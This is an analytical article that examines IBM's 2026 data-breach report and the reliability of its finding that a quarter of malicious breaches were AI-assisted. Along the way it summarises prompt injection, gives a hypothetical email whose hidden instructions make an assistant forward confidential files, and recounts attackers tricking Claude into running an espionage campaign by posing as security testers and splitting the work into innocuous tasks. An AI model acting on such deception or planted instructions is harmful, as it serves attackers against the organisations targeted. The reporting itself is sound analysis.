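# IBM's 2026 finding that a quarter of data breaches involve AI-assisted attacks

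## What IBM published and how the study was done

On 29 July 2026 the technology company IBM published the 21st edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a yearly study of organisations that have suffered a data breach and what it cost them. The announcement led with attackers' use of artificial intelligence. "One in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled", IBM (2026) wrote, a share 56% higher than the year before. These breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study, including accidental ones.

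IBM followed with editions for single countries and regions, and the trade press continued to cover the report until late August. The summary above FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) omits "malicious" from the finding, giving it as "more than one in four data breaches". Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) omits the same word and wrongly gives $6 million as the average cost of all breaches.

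### What counts as a breach

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the previous edition, defines a data breach as any event that potentially puts at risk records holding personal information, financial or medical account details, or other secret, confidential or proprietary data. The records can be on paper. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of a breach as a theft, because nobody has to have stolen or misused anything. A customer database left open on the internet would qualify even if no outsider ever found it.

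The researchers sort breaches into three groups by root cause. According to FM magazine, malicious attacks caused 55% of the breaches in the 2026 report, human error 23% and IT failure 22%. A year earlier the split was 51%, 26% and 23%. Malicious attacks include those by insiders, such as an employee who sells customer records. IBM's one-in-four figure is a share of the breaches caused by malicious attacks, so it excludes the 45% caused by human error or IT failure.

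### Who did the work

Ponemon Institute, an American research firm founded in 2002, recruits the participating organisations, interviews their staff and compiles the data. IBM pays for the research, analyses the data and publishes the report. Ponemon describes its research as independent. That may well be fair for the interviewing, but the key findings are IBM's analysis of Ponemon's data, according to the 2025 report, and IBM chose which of several hundred numbers would lead its announcement.

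IBM also sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that the findings favour, as ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), the closest published reading of the full 2026 report, points out. The overlap is visible in the four recommendations on the web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026): control the identities of AI agents, improve data security, manage AI systems wherever they run, and move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem, who leads the company's work on cyber crisis management, calls AI in security "a core control mechanism" rather than a discretionary purchase. The article ends with links to Guardium, an IBM data security product.

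ComplexDiscovery says that this interest does not make the data wrong but that readers should keep it in mind, which seems about right. The main worry is less that a sponsor will invent numbers than that it will choose questions, comparisons and a headline that emphasise large losses and remedies that money can buy. The study's usual readers also have little reason to want smaller figures, since SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes it as the one that security teams quietly use to justify next year's budget.

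ComplexDiscovery also noticed minor inconsistencies in IBM's report. One page says the average American breach cost rose 13% and is "over twice" the global average, while another says it rose 11% and is "nearly double". The American average rose from $10.22 million to $11.5 million, an increase of about 13%, and is about 2.3 times the global average of $4.99 million. FM magazine and Security Management both printed the 11% figure. These errors don't affect the finding about AI, but they are a reason to recompute the report's percentages before repeating them.

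### The organisations in the study

The 2026 report covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They come from 17 industries and 16 countries or regions. Some regions are groups of countries. In the 2025 edition, "Middle East" meant Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and "Latin America" meant Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Colombia.

Ponemon held 3,558 interviews, or about six per organisation. Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence models and applications a growing target for attackers* (2026) describes them as a survey of 3,558 security and top executives. The 2025 report lists a wider range of interviewees, including finance heads, IT practitioners, business-unit managers and risk managers, all familiar with the breach and the cost of resolving it. The interview count can mislead because Ponemon treats the organisation as its unit of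 analysis and combines the interviews from each one into a single account of what happened there. Any percentage is therefore based on a sample of at most 602 organisations.

Figures for a single industry are often based on a small part of the sample. In the 2025 report, healthcare made up 2% of the 600 organisations studied, or about a dozen. The much-repeated finding that healthcare breaches are the most expensive of any industry, at $7.42 million, is based on those dozen. Entertainment made up 1%, or about six.

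The national versions of the AI finding have the same weakness. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026) reports that AI played a part in 26% of malicious breaches in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, based on a sample of 34 organisations. If malicious attacks made up the same 55% of breaches there as worldwide, about 19 breaches were malicious and about five of those involved AI. One more would have raised the share to 32%, and one fewer would have cut it to 21%. The published figures for other countries fall within or close to that range. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports 26%, IBM's British edition (2026) reports 22%, and Mitchell (2026), in *Australia breach costs hit AUD $4.22 million, IBM says*, reports 32%. With samples of this size, a ranking of countries by exposure to AI-assisted attacks would mostly reflect chance.

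Ponemon also leaves out very small and very large breaches when it calculates the average cost. Each breach in the 2026 report exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records. The study therefore excludes breaches that affect millions of customers and those in which a small firm loses a few hundred records, so it can't measure how AI helps attackers in either case.

Ponemon recruits a new set of organisations each year and matches it to the earlier ones on characteristics such as industry, headcount, geography and size of breach. Matching keeps a year with unusually many banks, for example, from looking like a jump in costs. It cannot correct for differences the researchers did not match on, such as how good each organisation is at working out afterwards how the attackers got in. The 56% rise in the AI share is therefore a difference between two groups of organisations rather than a change observed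 in the same ones.

In May 2026, Ponemon sent the 602 participants a follow-up survey about the newest AI models, and 456 answered. Of these, 356 had heard the recent reports about highly advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The follow-up results IBM has published cover spending plans and the use of AI agents in defence. They add no breaches to the main study, which includes only breaches from before March 2026.

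### Limits that the researchers state

The 2025 report ends by listing the method's weaknesses more openly than most of the coverage does. ComplexDiscovery's account of the 2026 methodology repeats the main ones.

The most basic limitation is that the researchers chose their sample by judgement. Statisticians can generalise from a random sample because every breached organisation has a known chance of being selected, but in this study that chance is unknown. The "one in four" figure therefore describes only the malicious breaches that Ponemon studied. The share among all malicious breaches may be close to it or some way off, and the study's design provides no way to tell. The 2025 report describes its sample as "representative" in the same sentence that calls it nonstatistical. Presumably "representative" means that the researchers tried to cover a sensible spread of countries and industries.

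So nobody can properly attach a margin of error to any figure in the report, and the researchers themselves rule it out. This matters most for small changes. The average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 days to 247, which several outlets reported as the end of a five-year improvement. A six-day difference between two separately recruited groups could easily be due to chance in who was recruited. The 56% rise in the AI share is much larger and harder to dismiss that way, but no one can calculate how much harder from this design.

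Ponemon did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differ from those that agreed. The researchers concede that the underlying cost of the non-participants' breaches may be substantially different. A company facing a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry over a breach, for example, has good reason to keep quiet about it, and its breach was probably expensive. If many organisations declined for that reason, the averages in the report are too low.

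The researchers also believe that their sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes, so the cost figures and the AI share transfer poorly to a small business with no security staff. This bias could raise or lower the reported AI share. An experienced security team is more likely to recognise signs of AI in an attack, which would raise the share, but it may also stop the mass-produced AI phishing that succeeds against weaker targets, which would lower it. ComplexDiscovery reaches a similar conclusion about the report's AI governance figures, where bias in one direction looks more likely than in the other, but the study's design cannot establish its direction or size.

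The study also relies entirely on what people said in interviews. The 2025 report warns that respondents may not have given accurate or truthful answers, and that the costs are extrapolations rather than actual cost data. Ponemon promises confidentiality and collects nothing that would identify an organisation. This probably makes people more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking an answer against a court filing or a forensic report on the same breach. Even honest respondents may not know whether an attacker used AI, since victims see the results of an attack but seldom the tools behind it. Another 11% of the organisations that suffered a malicious attack told Ponemon they could not determine whether AI was involved.

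The researchers also left some variables out of their analysis, including organisational characteristics, and they say that no one can determine how much these might explain the results. Two groups of breaches can therefore differ in average cost for reasons the study didn't measure.

Finally, because Ponemon set out to learn what breaches cost, it reasonably recruited only organisations that had suffered one. The report therefore can't be used to estimate a given company's chance of a breach, with or without AI on the attacker's side, because that calculation also needs data on organisations that had no breach. The study also leaves out failed attacks. If AI-assisted attempts doubled over the year and defenders stopped all the extra ones, the one-in-four figure would not change.

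For the same reason, the AI-assisted share of malicious breaches can rise without any rise in the number of AI-assisted breaches. Suppose a country had 600 malicious breaches in one year and 400 the next, with 100 of them AI-assisted each year. The share would rise from 17% to 25%. Nothing suggests that this happened between the 2025 and 2026 reports, and a real increase seems more likely. But Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations however many breaches occur, so its data cannot distinguish the two cases. IBM nonetheless wrote in the British edition of its announcement that AI-driven cyberattacks "surged 56% globally", which is a claim about the number of attacks, which the study did not count.

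## What counts as an AI-assisted attack

A malicious breach falls into IBM's headline category if the attacker used AI. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), the British edition of the announcement, uses three terms for these attacks: "AI generated" in its title, "AI-driven" in its first sentence and "AI-enabled" further down. "AI-assisted" fits better, because the other terms suggest that a machine produced or ran the whole attack, which the category doesn't require. When IBM introduced the category in its 2025 report, it described these as breaches that "involved attackers using AI", with no minimum for how much AI or at what stage. Read literally, this covers both a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of one email and a group that has AI carry out most of an intrusion.

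### Attacks on AI systems and shadow AI

The study also counts attacks on AI systems and incidents involving shadow AI, and people often confuse both with AI-assisted attacks.

An attack on an AI system targets the victim's own AI model or application. In the 2026 report, 21% of breached organisations reported one, up from 13% a year earlier. Some of these attacks exploit the model itself. In model inversion, an attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses its answers to reconstruct private data from its training. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts on them. But the most common weak points were in the ordinary software around the model. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) attributes 27% of these incidents to compromised applications, plug-ins and programming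 interfaces, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. An attack on an AI system does not have to use AI. For example, an intruder could steal the password to a chatbot's plug-in and copy the customer database behind it.

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The share of organisations reporting a security incident that involved it rose from 20% to 43%. One form that ComplexDiscovery mentions, an analyst pasting customer records into a consumer chatbot, involves no attacker. Only 49% of the shadow AI incidents caused data loss or compromise, perhaps because the question was broad. In 2025 the researchers asked whether an organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI", so an organisation could say yes even if shadow AI hadn't caused the breach under study. If they used the same wording in 2026, some of the 43% had a shadow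 AI incident and a separate breach with another cause.

A single breach can fall into one, two or all three categories:

- **One.** A caller with a cloned voice persuades a help desk to reset an executive's password, then downloads customer records. This is an AI-assisted attack only.
- **Two.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used the company's Claude models in their intrusions and also stole victims' keys to AI services. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. For the owner of that key this was an AI-assisted attack and, on IBM's definition, probably an attack on an AI system too.
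- **All three.** An employee connects an unapproved AI assistant to a work mailbox. An attacker uses a language model to compose an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards confidential files. (This example is hypothetical.)

The three percentages can't be added together because of this overlap, and because the one-in-four figure is a share of malicious breaches while the other two are shares of all breached organisations.

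The labels are easy to confuse. IBM uses "AI-related breach" to mean an attack on an AI model or application, which about one in five organisations worldwide reported. ITPro's *One-in-five breaches are now AI-related, IBM warns* (2026) uses almost the same phrase for the 22% of British malicious breaches that were AI-assisted, and wrongly presents that figure as 22% of British firms. Two of IBM's average costs also round to $6 million. The figure on IBM's web page for the 2026 report is for model inversion attacks ($6.07 million), while the one in the announcement is for AI-assisted attacks ($6.04 million). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) keeps all three categories separate in its short summary.

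### The types of AI-assisted attack

IBM reports that deepfake impersonation made up 45% of AI-assisted attacks, AI-enabled malware 19% and AI-generated phishing 17%. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives phishing as 19%, probably because the law firm repeated the malware figure by mistake. IBM doesn't identify the remaining 19% of attacks in its announcements.

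These percentages describe a small group of about 83 organisations, if malicious attacks caused 55% of the 602 breaches and a quarter of those attacks involved AI. Deepfakes would then account for about 37 of the organisations, malware for 16 and phishing for 14.

**Deepfake impersonation** uses AI-generated voice, video or images to pass as a real person. Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person, which are often public for senior executives, to produce new speech in the same voice. Video tools can replace the attacker's face with that person's during a live call. Rob Greig, chief information officer of the British engineering firm Arup, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, and that the result "wasn't particularly convincing".

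An impersonator who wants data usually needs access to an account. A caller who sounds like a travelling executive might ask the help desk for a new password, or ask a colleague to send a file. After a password reset, the intruder logs in as a legitimate user, so security software has much less to detect. Security Management reports that phishing by phone call or text message featured in 17% of attacks in the 2026 report, and social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff in 13%. Those figures include callers who used their own voices, so they can't be used to estimate how common voice cloning is.

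**AI-enabled malware** is harder to define. Malware is software that an attacker runs on a victim's computer, typically to copy files, steal passwords or encrypt data until the victim pays a ransom. AI can write malware or rewrite it to get past security products. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt it until no product detected it. Some newer malware also sends queries to an AI model while it runs.

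IBM's label could cover all of these, and other companies define the category differently. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, collected 405 samples of malware involving AI, ranging from brand impersonation to programs in which AI makes decisions in a loop. Only 12 had turned up on its customers' protected machines.

**AI-generated phishing** uses a message to get the recipient to enter a password on a fake website, open an infected file or approve a login. A language model can write the message in any major language and tailor it to the recipient. IBM had found before the 2025 report that generative AI cut the time needed to write a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes. But a phishing campaign also needs a list of addresses, a fake login page and someone to exploit the stolen passwords, and faster writing doesn't by itself make recipients more likely to fall for the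 message. A later version of ComplexDiscovery's article gives the category's full name as "AI-generated phishing or other communication", so it may also include other messages, such as fake chats.

In the 2025 report, phishing led with 37% of AI-assisted attacks, followed by deepfakes with 35%, and the chart showed no figure for malware. Growth in the other types accounts for only part of the fall in phishing's share. If the two years are comparable, AI-generated phishing fell from about 6% of the breaches IBM counted (37% of 16%) to about 4% (17% of 25%), while deepfakes rose from about 6% to 11%.

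Criminals are unlikely to have cut back on AI-written phishing, since AI makes writing cheap and easy, and Alston & Bird note that phishing of all kinds was again the most common way into an organisation. More likely, victims stopped noticing the AI. A fluent, well-researched phishing email may have seemed machine-written in 2024 but ordinary a year later. The types also overlap. A phone call that uses a cloned voice to ask for a password is both a deepfake and a form of phishing, and respondents may have become more inclined to call it a deepfake. With groups this small, some of the change could also be chance.

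### What AI did and what people did

Three well-documented cases show how much the role of AI can vary.

Early in 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, to fraudsters. According to the South China Morning Post, the fraud began with a phishing message. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud after checking with head office in Britain, about a week after it began. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. AI supplied the faces and voices, but as far as the published accounts show, people did the rest, including the employee who made the transfers in good faith.

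The Arup case is probably the best-known deepfake attack on a company, but it wouldn't count in IBM's study because it was a fraud, not a data breach. Greig said that the fraudsters compromised none of the firm's systems and that "there was no data affected". The 45% figure therefore covers only deepfakes that led to a breach, and IBM's study can't be used to estimate how much money companies lose to fake executives.

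AI did far more of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

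A human operator began by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. An operator reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead. Claude then collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and an operator approved what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity.

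People made the strategic decisions and had to trick Claude. They told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. They also had to check its work, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

The third case is closer to everyday crime. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a ransomware attack that X-Force, the company's threat intelligence team, responded to in early 2026. The attackers, a group X-Force calls Hive0163, began with a trick that typically uses a fake verification page to get someone to paste and run a malicious command on their own computer. This installed malware that the group was already known for. The attackers later added a new backdoor, a program that kept their access to one server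 open for more than a week. X-Force named it Slopoly and concluded that a language model had probably written it.

X-Force judged Slopoly technically "mediocre at best". The group had several other backdoors in place and used its usual ransomware. The investigators suspect the group was testing Slopoly during a live attack. AI contributed one of several tools, and the attack would probably have gone much the same way without it. Under a literal reading of IBM's definition, though, it counts as an AI-assisted attack just as much as the espionage campaign does.

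### What a victim can find out

In each of these cases, someone could recognise that AI had been used. The Arup employee could ask head office whether the call had been real, specialists examined the Slopoly code, and Anthropic could read what the spies had asked Claude to do. Most victims can check whether a call was real, and some can pay specialists to examine code, but hardly any have the AI provider's records.

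A fake voice or face is easier to notice because the real person can deny having made the call. If a chief financial officer denies making a video call, someone must have faked it, and AI is nearly the only practical way to fake live video of a familiar colleague. A phone call is less clear-cut because a good human mimic might manage a short one. The employee who took the call also remembers the conversation, and an expert may have a recording to examine.

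The same check reveals much less about an email. If the supposed sender denies writing it, the victim knows that the sender's name was false but still doesn't know who or what wrote the text. Good grammar is not evidence of AI, because plenty of criminals write well or hire someone who does. A large batch of carefully personalised messages is a better clue, but one victim may see only a few of them.

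Code sometimes contains more evidence. The X-Force investigators concluded that AI had likely written Slopoly because it had extensive comments, thorough error handling and accurately named variables, all typical of AI-written software. The program also contained a function that it never used, perhaps left over from repeated rounds of prompting. Its comments described it as "polymorphic", meaning able to change its own code, which it couldn't do. None of this is conclusive, as human programmers also write comments and leave unused functions behind. The investigators couldn't determine which model had written the program.

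IBM's investigators could examine the comments and names in Slopoly's code only because it was a script, which an attacker installs in readable form. Many other programs are compiled, or turned into machine code, before they are distributed, which removes the comments and usually most of the names. The investigators say AI-written code is much harder to spot once it has been compiled. An attacker can also delete the comments from a script, so the evidence of AI use is best when attackers are careless and use simple tools.

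An organisation targeted in the espionage campaign would have had even less evidence that AI was involved. It might have seen several requests per second and traces of standard, freely available hacking tools, but conventional automated attacks look like that too. Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and without such a notice a victim could easily have recorded the attack as an ordinary intrusion. Anthropic can also see only the use of its own models. If attackers run an openly available model on their own computers, no provider has a record of it.

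Anthropic's records of misuse differ a good deal from what victims report. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, almost the same period as IBM's study. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use, by 67.3% of the accounts, was building offensive tools such as malware. In IBM's study, malware made up 19% of AI-assisted attacks. The comparison is rough, because many banned accounts may never have been used in a breach and one account can have several uses. But the gap is consistent with victims noticing fake voices and missing AI-written code.

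### How organisations answered anyway

IBM's figure depends on the victims' own judgement. Most of them have little evidence, so the 11% who said they couldn't tell whether AI was involved seems remarkably low. In the 2025 report, 8% of breached organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an attack on an AI system, and 11% were unsure whether they had had a shadow AI incident. Those questions concern an organisation's own systems and staff, which it can investigate. AI-assisted attacks involve tools on the attacker's computer, so one would expect far more organisations to be unsure about them. The similar shares suggest that many organisations answered yes or no based on an impression.

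An answer of "no" probably often means "we saw no sign of it". The two are nearly equivalent for a deepfake video call, but almost nobody has the evidence to confidently rule out AI use in malware or in research that the attacker did in advance.

### Hard cases

Even a victim with perfect information would sometimes struggle to answer, because IBM's published definition doesn't settle how much AI is enough.

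A criminal might write a phishing email in Russian and run it through a translation service before sending it to a company in Germany. Modern translation services run on AI, so a resulting breach would count as AI-assisted if the term is read literally. But criminals were translating phishing emails long before anyone talked about AI-assisted attacks, and few interviewees would think of this as one. If translation counts, the category probably includes a large share of phishing across language borders. The victim also can't know that AI was used, because it only receives an email in decent German.

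A programmer who writes malware with a coding assistant might use it to produce the whole program, write one function or correct a single error. A model probably wrote most of the Slopoly script, but the script was a small part of the attack. The OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes the attack because a language model helped to develop malware that caused harm. Under that rule, it doesn't matter how important the malware was. The rule works for a database of published cases, where investigators have already examined the code. In a survey, the answer would depend on whether the victim had hired anyone able to recognise AI-written code.

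An attacker might also use AI only to choose targets. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of people to phish, among many other things. If another group used AI only for this and wrote its emails and malware by hand, the AI would influence, perhaps decisively, who suffered a breach, but leave no trace on the victim's systems. The literal definition includes such a breach, but surveying victims would almost never reveal it.

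Anthropic instead tries to measure how much difference the AI made. It calls this uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Uplift is closer to what most readers of IBM's headline want to know. It would be low for the Slopoly attack and high for the espionage campaign, while for the translated email it would depend on whether the criminal could have written decent German unaided. But estimating uplift requires judging what would have happened without AI, which is hard for a breached company to do. Asking whether the attacker used AI is simpler, though it groups trivial uses with decisive ones.

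### How the count could be too high or too low

Over-reporting could have several causes. After a year of news about AI-powered crime, staff may attribute any unusually polished or fast attack to AI. Some may prefer that explanation because losing data to an advanced new technology is less embarrassing than losing it to a reused password. Outside investigators and security suppliers can also have an incentive to blame AI if they sell defences against it. Some respondents may have confused attacks that used AI with attacks on AI systems, and called an attack "AI-driven" because their company's chatbot leaked data. Interviewees from outside the security team would often have been repeating what others had told them.

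Growing awareness could also inflate the increase since 2025. If victims had become better at recognising deepfakes, or quicker to suspect them, the reported share would have risen even with no change in attackers' behaviour. The growth in AI-assisted attacks between the two reports was concentrated in deepfakes, the type that people are most able to recognise and have heard most about. This could reflect a real surge in deepfakes just as well as greater awareness of them, and the survey answers alone can't separate the two.

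Under-reporting mostly comes from uses of AI that leave nothing for the victim to find. It gets worse with time, because after the average delay of 247 days an organisation may have deleted the relevant logs and call recordings. The 11% who couldn't tell whether AI was involved could alone raise the share from about 25% to at most 36%, and nobody knows how many other organisations wrongly answered "no".

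The use of AI is especially easy to miss in breaches through suppliers. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same operation they took login tokens for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A customer may learn only that its supplier has lost some data. If Ponemon had asked one of the 200 whether the attackers used AI, that customer might well have answered "no" or "don't know".

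Whether a quarter is too high or too low depends on how an AI-assisted attack is defined. If any use of AI counts, the true share among the breaches studied is probably well above a quarter, because AI help with writing, translation and code is cheap, widespread and nearly invisible to victims. If an attack counts only when it would have failed or done much less damage without AI, a quarter could easily be too high. Under either definition, the deepfake figure is the most trustworthy of the three, since a victim can usually establish that a call was fake. The phishing and malware figures mainly reflect what victims noticed or suspected.

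## A quarter of which breaches

IBM's one-in-four figure is a share of the organisations that suffered a malicious attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) describes it this way, as do ComplexDiscovery and the body of FM magazine's article. Their wording is so similar that all three probably followed the full report.

### From 602 organisations to 83

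An estimated 83 breaches involved an attacker who used AI, as far as the victims knew. That is a quarter of the roughly 331 malicious breaches and about 14% of all 602 breaches studied. IBM's announcements give only rounded percentages, so the real count could be between about 80 and 85.

The 11% who couldn't tell whether AI was involved are about 36 organisations. If AI was involved in every case, the total number of AI-assisted breaches would be about 119, or 20% of all breaches. IBM includes these organisations in the base. If they are excluded, the share among victims of malicious attacks is 28%.

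The 14% could also be slightly low because some breaches have mixed causes. If an employee leaves a customer database open on the internet and a criminal uses AI to find and copy it, Ponemon might reasonably record the root cause as human error, which would exclude the breach from the AI count. The 2025 report gives no rule for such cases.

### The missing word

Many of the errors in the coverage come from applying IBM's figure to a larger group of breaches, usually by leaving out "malicious". Fierce Network's *1 in 4 security breaches are AI-enabled* (2026) reprints IBM's announcement, which has the word in its first sentence, under a headline that omits it. Three weeks later, KnowBe4's *One-Quarter of Breaches Are Enabled by AI-Driven Attacks* (2026), a summary from a company that sells security training, left it out of both the title and the first sentence. A quarter of all 602 breaches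 would be about 150, so this version overstates the number of AI-assisted breaches in the study by about 80%.

How much this misleads people depends on what they think a breach is. Someone who pictures hackers breaking in will get roughly the right idea, because they have already excluded misdirected emails and failed servers. A risk manager who applies the 25% to a log of every data incident at the company will overestimate the number of AI-assisted attacks.

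Baker Donelson wrote that "more than one in four organizations" experienced an attack that used AI, which sounds as if it refers to organisations in general. The study included only organisations that had suffered a breach, and even among those, only about 14% experienced such an attack. *One in Four Malicious Breaches Are Now AI-Enabled* (Valverde, 2026) correctly limits the figure to malicious breaches in its title, but its opening sentence refers to "malicious cyberattacks", which also include the failed attacks that the study leaves out.

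IBM shares the blame with journalists and law firms. In the British edition of its announcement, it wrote that "more than one in four organisations globally, and 22% in the UK" had reported AI-generated attacks. The title of that edition includes "malicious", but a reader who quoted only the paragraph with the numbers would get the base wrong.

### The 56% rise

The 2025 report put the share of breaches with AI-assisted attackers at 16%. This year's figure is 25%, a rise of nine percentage points. The 56% is the relative increase (25 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.56).

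IBM often presents changes in this relative form. Malicious attacks rose four points, from 51% to 55% of all breaches, which Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) gives as "up almost 8%". Without the earlier figure, a reader could easily think the share rose from 47% to 55%. IBM's 2025 report gave both forms for one finding, describing a move from 36% to 40% as a four-point difference and an 11% increase. The main 2026 announcement gives the 56% increase but not the 16% starting figure.

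Dividing one rounded percentage by another also makes the result look more exact than it is. The 16% could be anything from 15.5% to 16.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the rise before rounding could have been anywhere from 48% to 65%.

IBM's British announcement described this change in share as a surge in attacks, and other sources make the same mistake. IBM's web page for the 2026 report calls the 56% an "increase in AI-driven attacks", and Kessem makes the same claim in an article for IBM. A table in eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists the 56% as a sign that AI is accelerating "attack volume". Baker Donelson calls the increase "exponential", but two yearly figures are not enough to tell exponential growth from a steady climb or a single jump.

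Depending on what the 16% was a share of, the number of AI-assisted breaches in IBM's sample rose by about 70% or fell by about a seventh, so 56% isn't the change in that number either.

### What the 16% was a share of

In 2025 IBM wrote that 16% of "data breaches" involved attackers using AI. It did not say whether this meant all 600 breaches in that year's study or only the 51% that were malicious (about 306).

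| | If the 16% was a share of malicious breaches | If the 16% was a share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted breaches, 2025 report | about 49 | about 96 |
| AI-assisted breaches, 2026 report | about 83 | about 83 |
| Share of malicious breaches | rose from 16% to 25% | fell from 31% to 25% |
| Share of all breaches | rose from 8% to 14% | fell from 16% to 14% |

If both years' figures are shares of malicious breaches, the rise is real within the sample. The number of AI-assisted breaches grew faster than their share, because malicious breaches also became more common. If the 2025 figure is a share of all breaches, IBM calculated the rise from two figures that aren't comparable, and AI-assisted attacks became less common in its sample, both as a share of all breaches and as a share of malicious ones.

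The 2025 wording favours the second reading. The report's chart of attack types describes the victims as "organizations that experienced a breach", and IBM's announcement, *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), refers to 16% of "breaches studied". Elsewhere in the report, IBM usually notes when a chart covers a smaller group, such as organisations with an AI governance policy. It added no note limiting the attack-type chart to malicious breaches.

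But IBM's wording is weak evidence, because it was just as loose in 2026, when the British announcement referred to organisations in general although the base was malicious breaches. IBM could easily have written "breaches" for "malicious breaches" in 2025 too. Ponemon may also have put the question only to victims of an attack, since asking whether the attacker used AI makes little sense when there was no attacker. And IBM analysed the data for both years, so it presumably checked that the two figures were comparable before using them in a headline.

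That expectation is reasonable but can't be relied on. ComplexDiscovery found a comparison elsewhere in the 2026 report whose two figures come from different groups. IBM charts the share of organisations planning to spend more on security "before" and "after" they learned of the newest AI models, at 64% and 85%. The 64% comes from the full sample of 602, while the 85% comes from the 356 organisations that answered the follow-up survey and had heard of those models. Some of the difference could reflect which organisations were in the second group.

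On balance, malicious breaches seem the likelier base for the 16%. If the base were all breaches, AI would have played a part in 31% of malicious breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, and in a smaller share the following year, even though AI tools became better and easier to get. But this argument assumes that AI-assisted attacks were unlikely to become less common, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that they are rising. A chart of both years that states the base would settle the matter, but IBM's announcements don't include one. Until IBM states the 2025 base, the 56% increase is best treated as provisional, though the 25% doesn't depend on that base.

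### How much could be chance

Even if the bases match, luck in which organisations took part could account for some of the rise. Although a sample chosen by judgement has no true margin of error, the margin for a random sample of the same size gives a rough idea of what luck alone can do. The standard formula for a 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of breaches it is calculated from. With p = 0.25 and n = 331, the result is 0.047, or about five percentage points. If the true share in a large population of malicious breaches were 25%, about 95 in 100 random samples of this size would give a figure between 20% and 30%.

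The same formula gives a margin of about four points for the 16% in 2025, assuming a base of 306 malicious breaches. The nine-point difference between the years has a margin of about six points, wider than that of either figure, because chance affects both samples. The relative rise could be anywhere from about 14% to about 115%. Two random samples from populations with the same true share would differ by nine points or more only about once in 200 tries. So if the bases match, chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but 56% is too exact a figure for these data.

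If the 16% was a share of all breaches, the comparable figure fell by about two points, with a margin of error of about four. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the fair description would be "no clear change" rather than "a decline".

The true uncertainty is larger than these margins because the formula assumes that every breach had the same chance of selection and that every answer was correct, which isn't the case here. About 212 organisations said that the attack on them did not involve AI. If one in ten of them were wrong, and nobody had wrongly answered yes, the share would rise from 25% to 31%. That shift is bigger than the five-point margin, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce this kind of error.

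### National shares

Chance affects the figures for single countries or regions much more. The 26% for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg represents about five of 19 malicious breaches. A version of the margin calculation designed for small samples gives a range of roughly 10% to 50%, so AI-assisted attacks could be a minor problem there or account for half of malicious breaches.

IBM's Benelux announcement contains a second 26% figure, the share of organisations there that don't use AI and automation in their own security. It is a share of all 34 organisations, so it represents about nine of them, compared with five for the AI-attack figure.

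The British edition gives no sample size. In the 2025 report, British organisations made up 8% of the sample, Indian ones 9% and Australian ones 5%. If those proportions held in 2026, and if malicious attacks caused 55% of breaches in each country, Britain's 22% represents about six AI-assisted breaches, India's 26% about eight and Australia's 32% about five.

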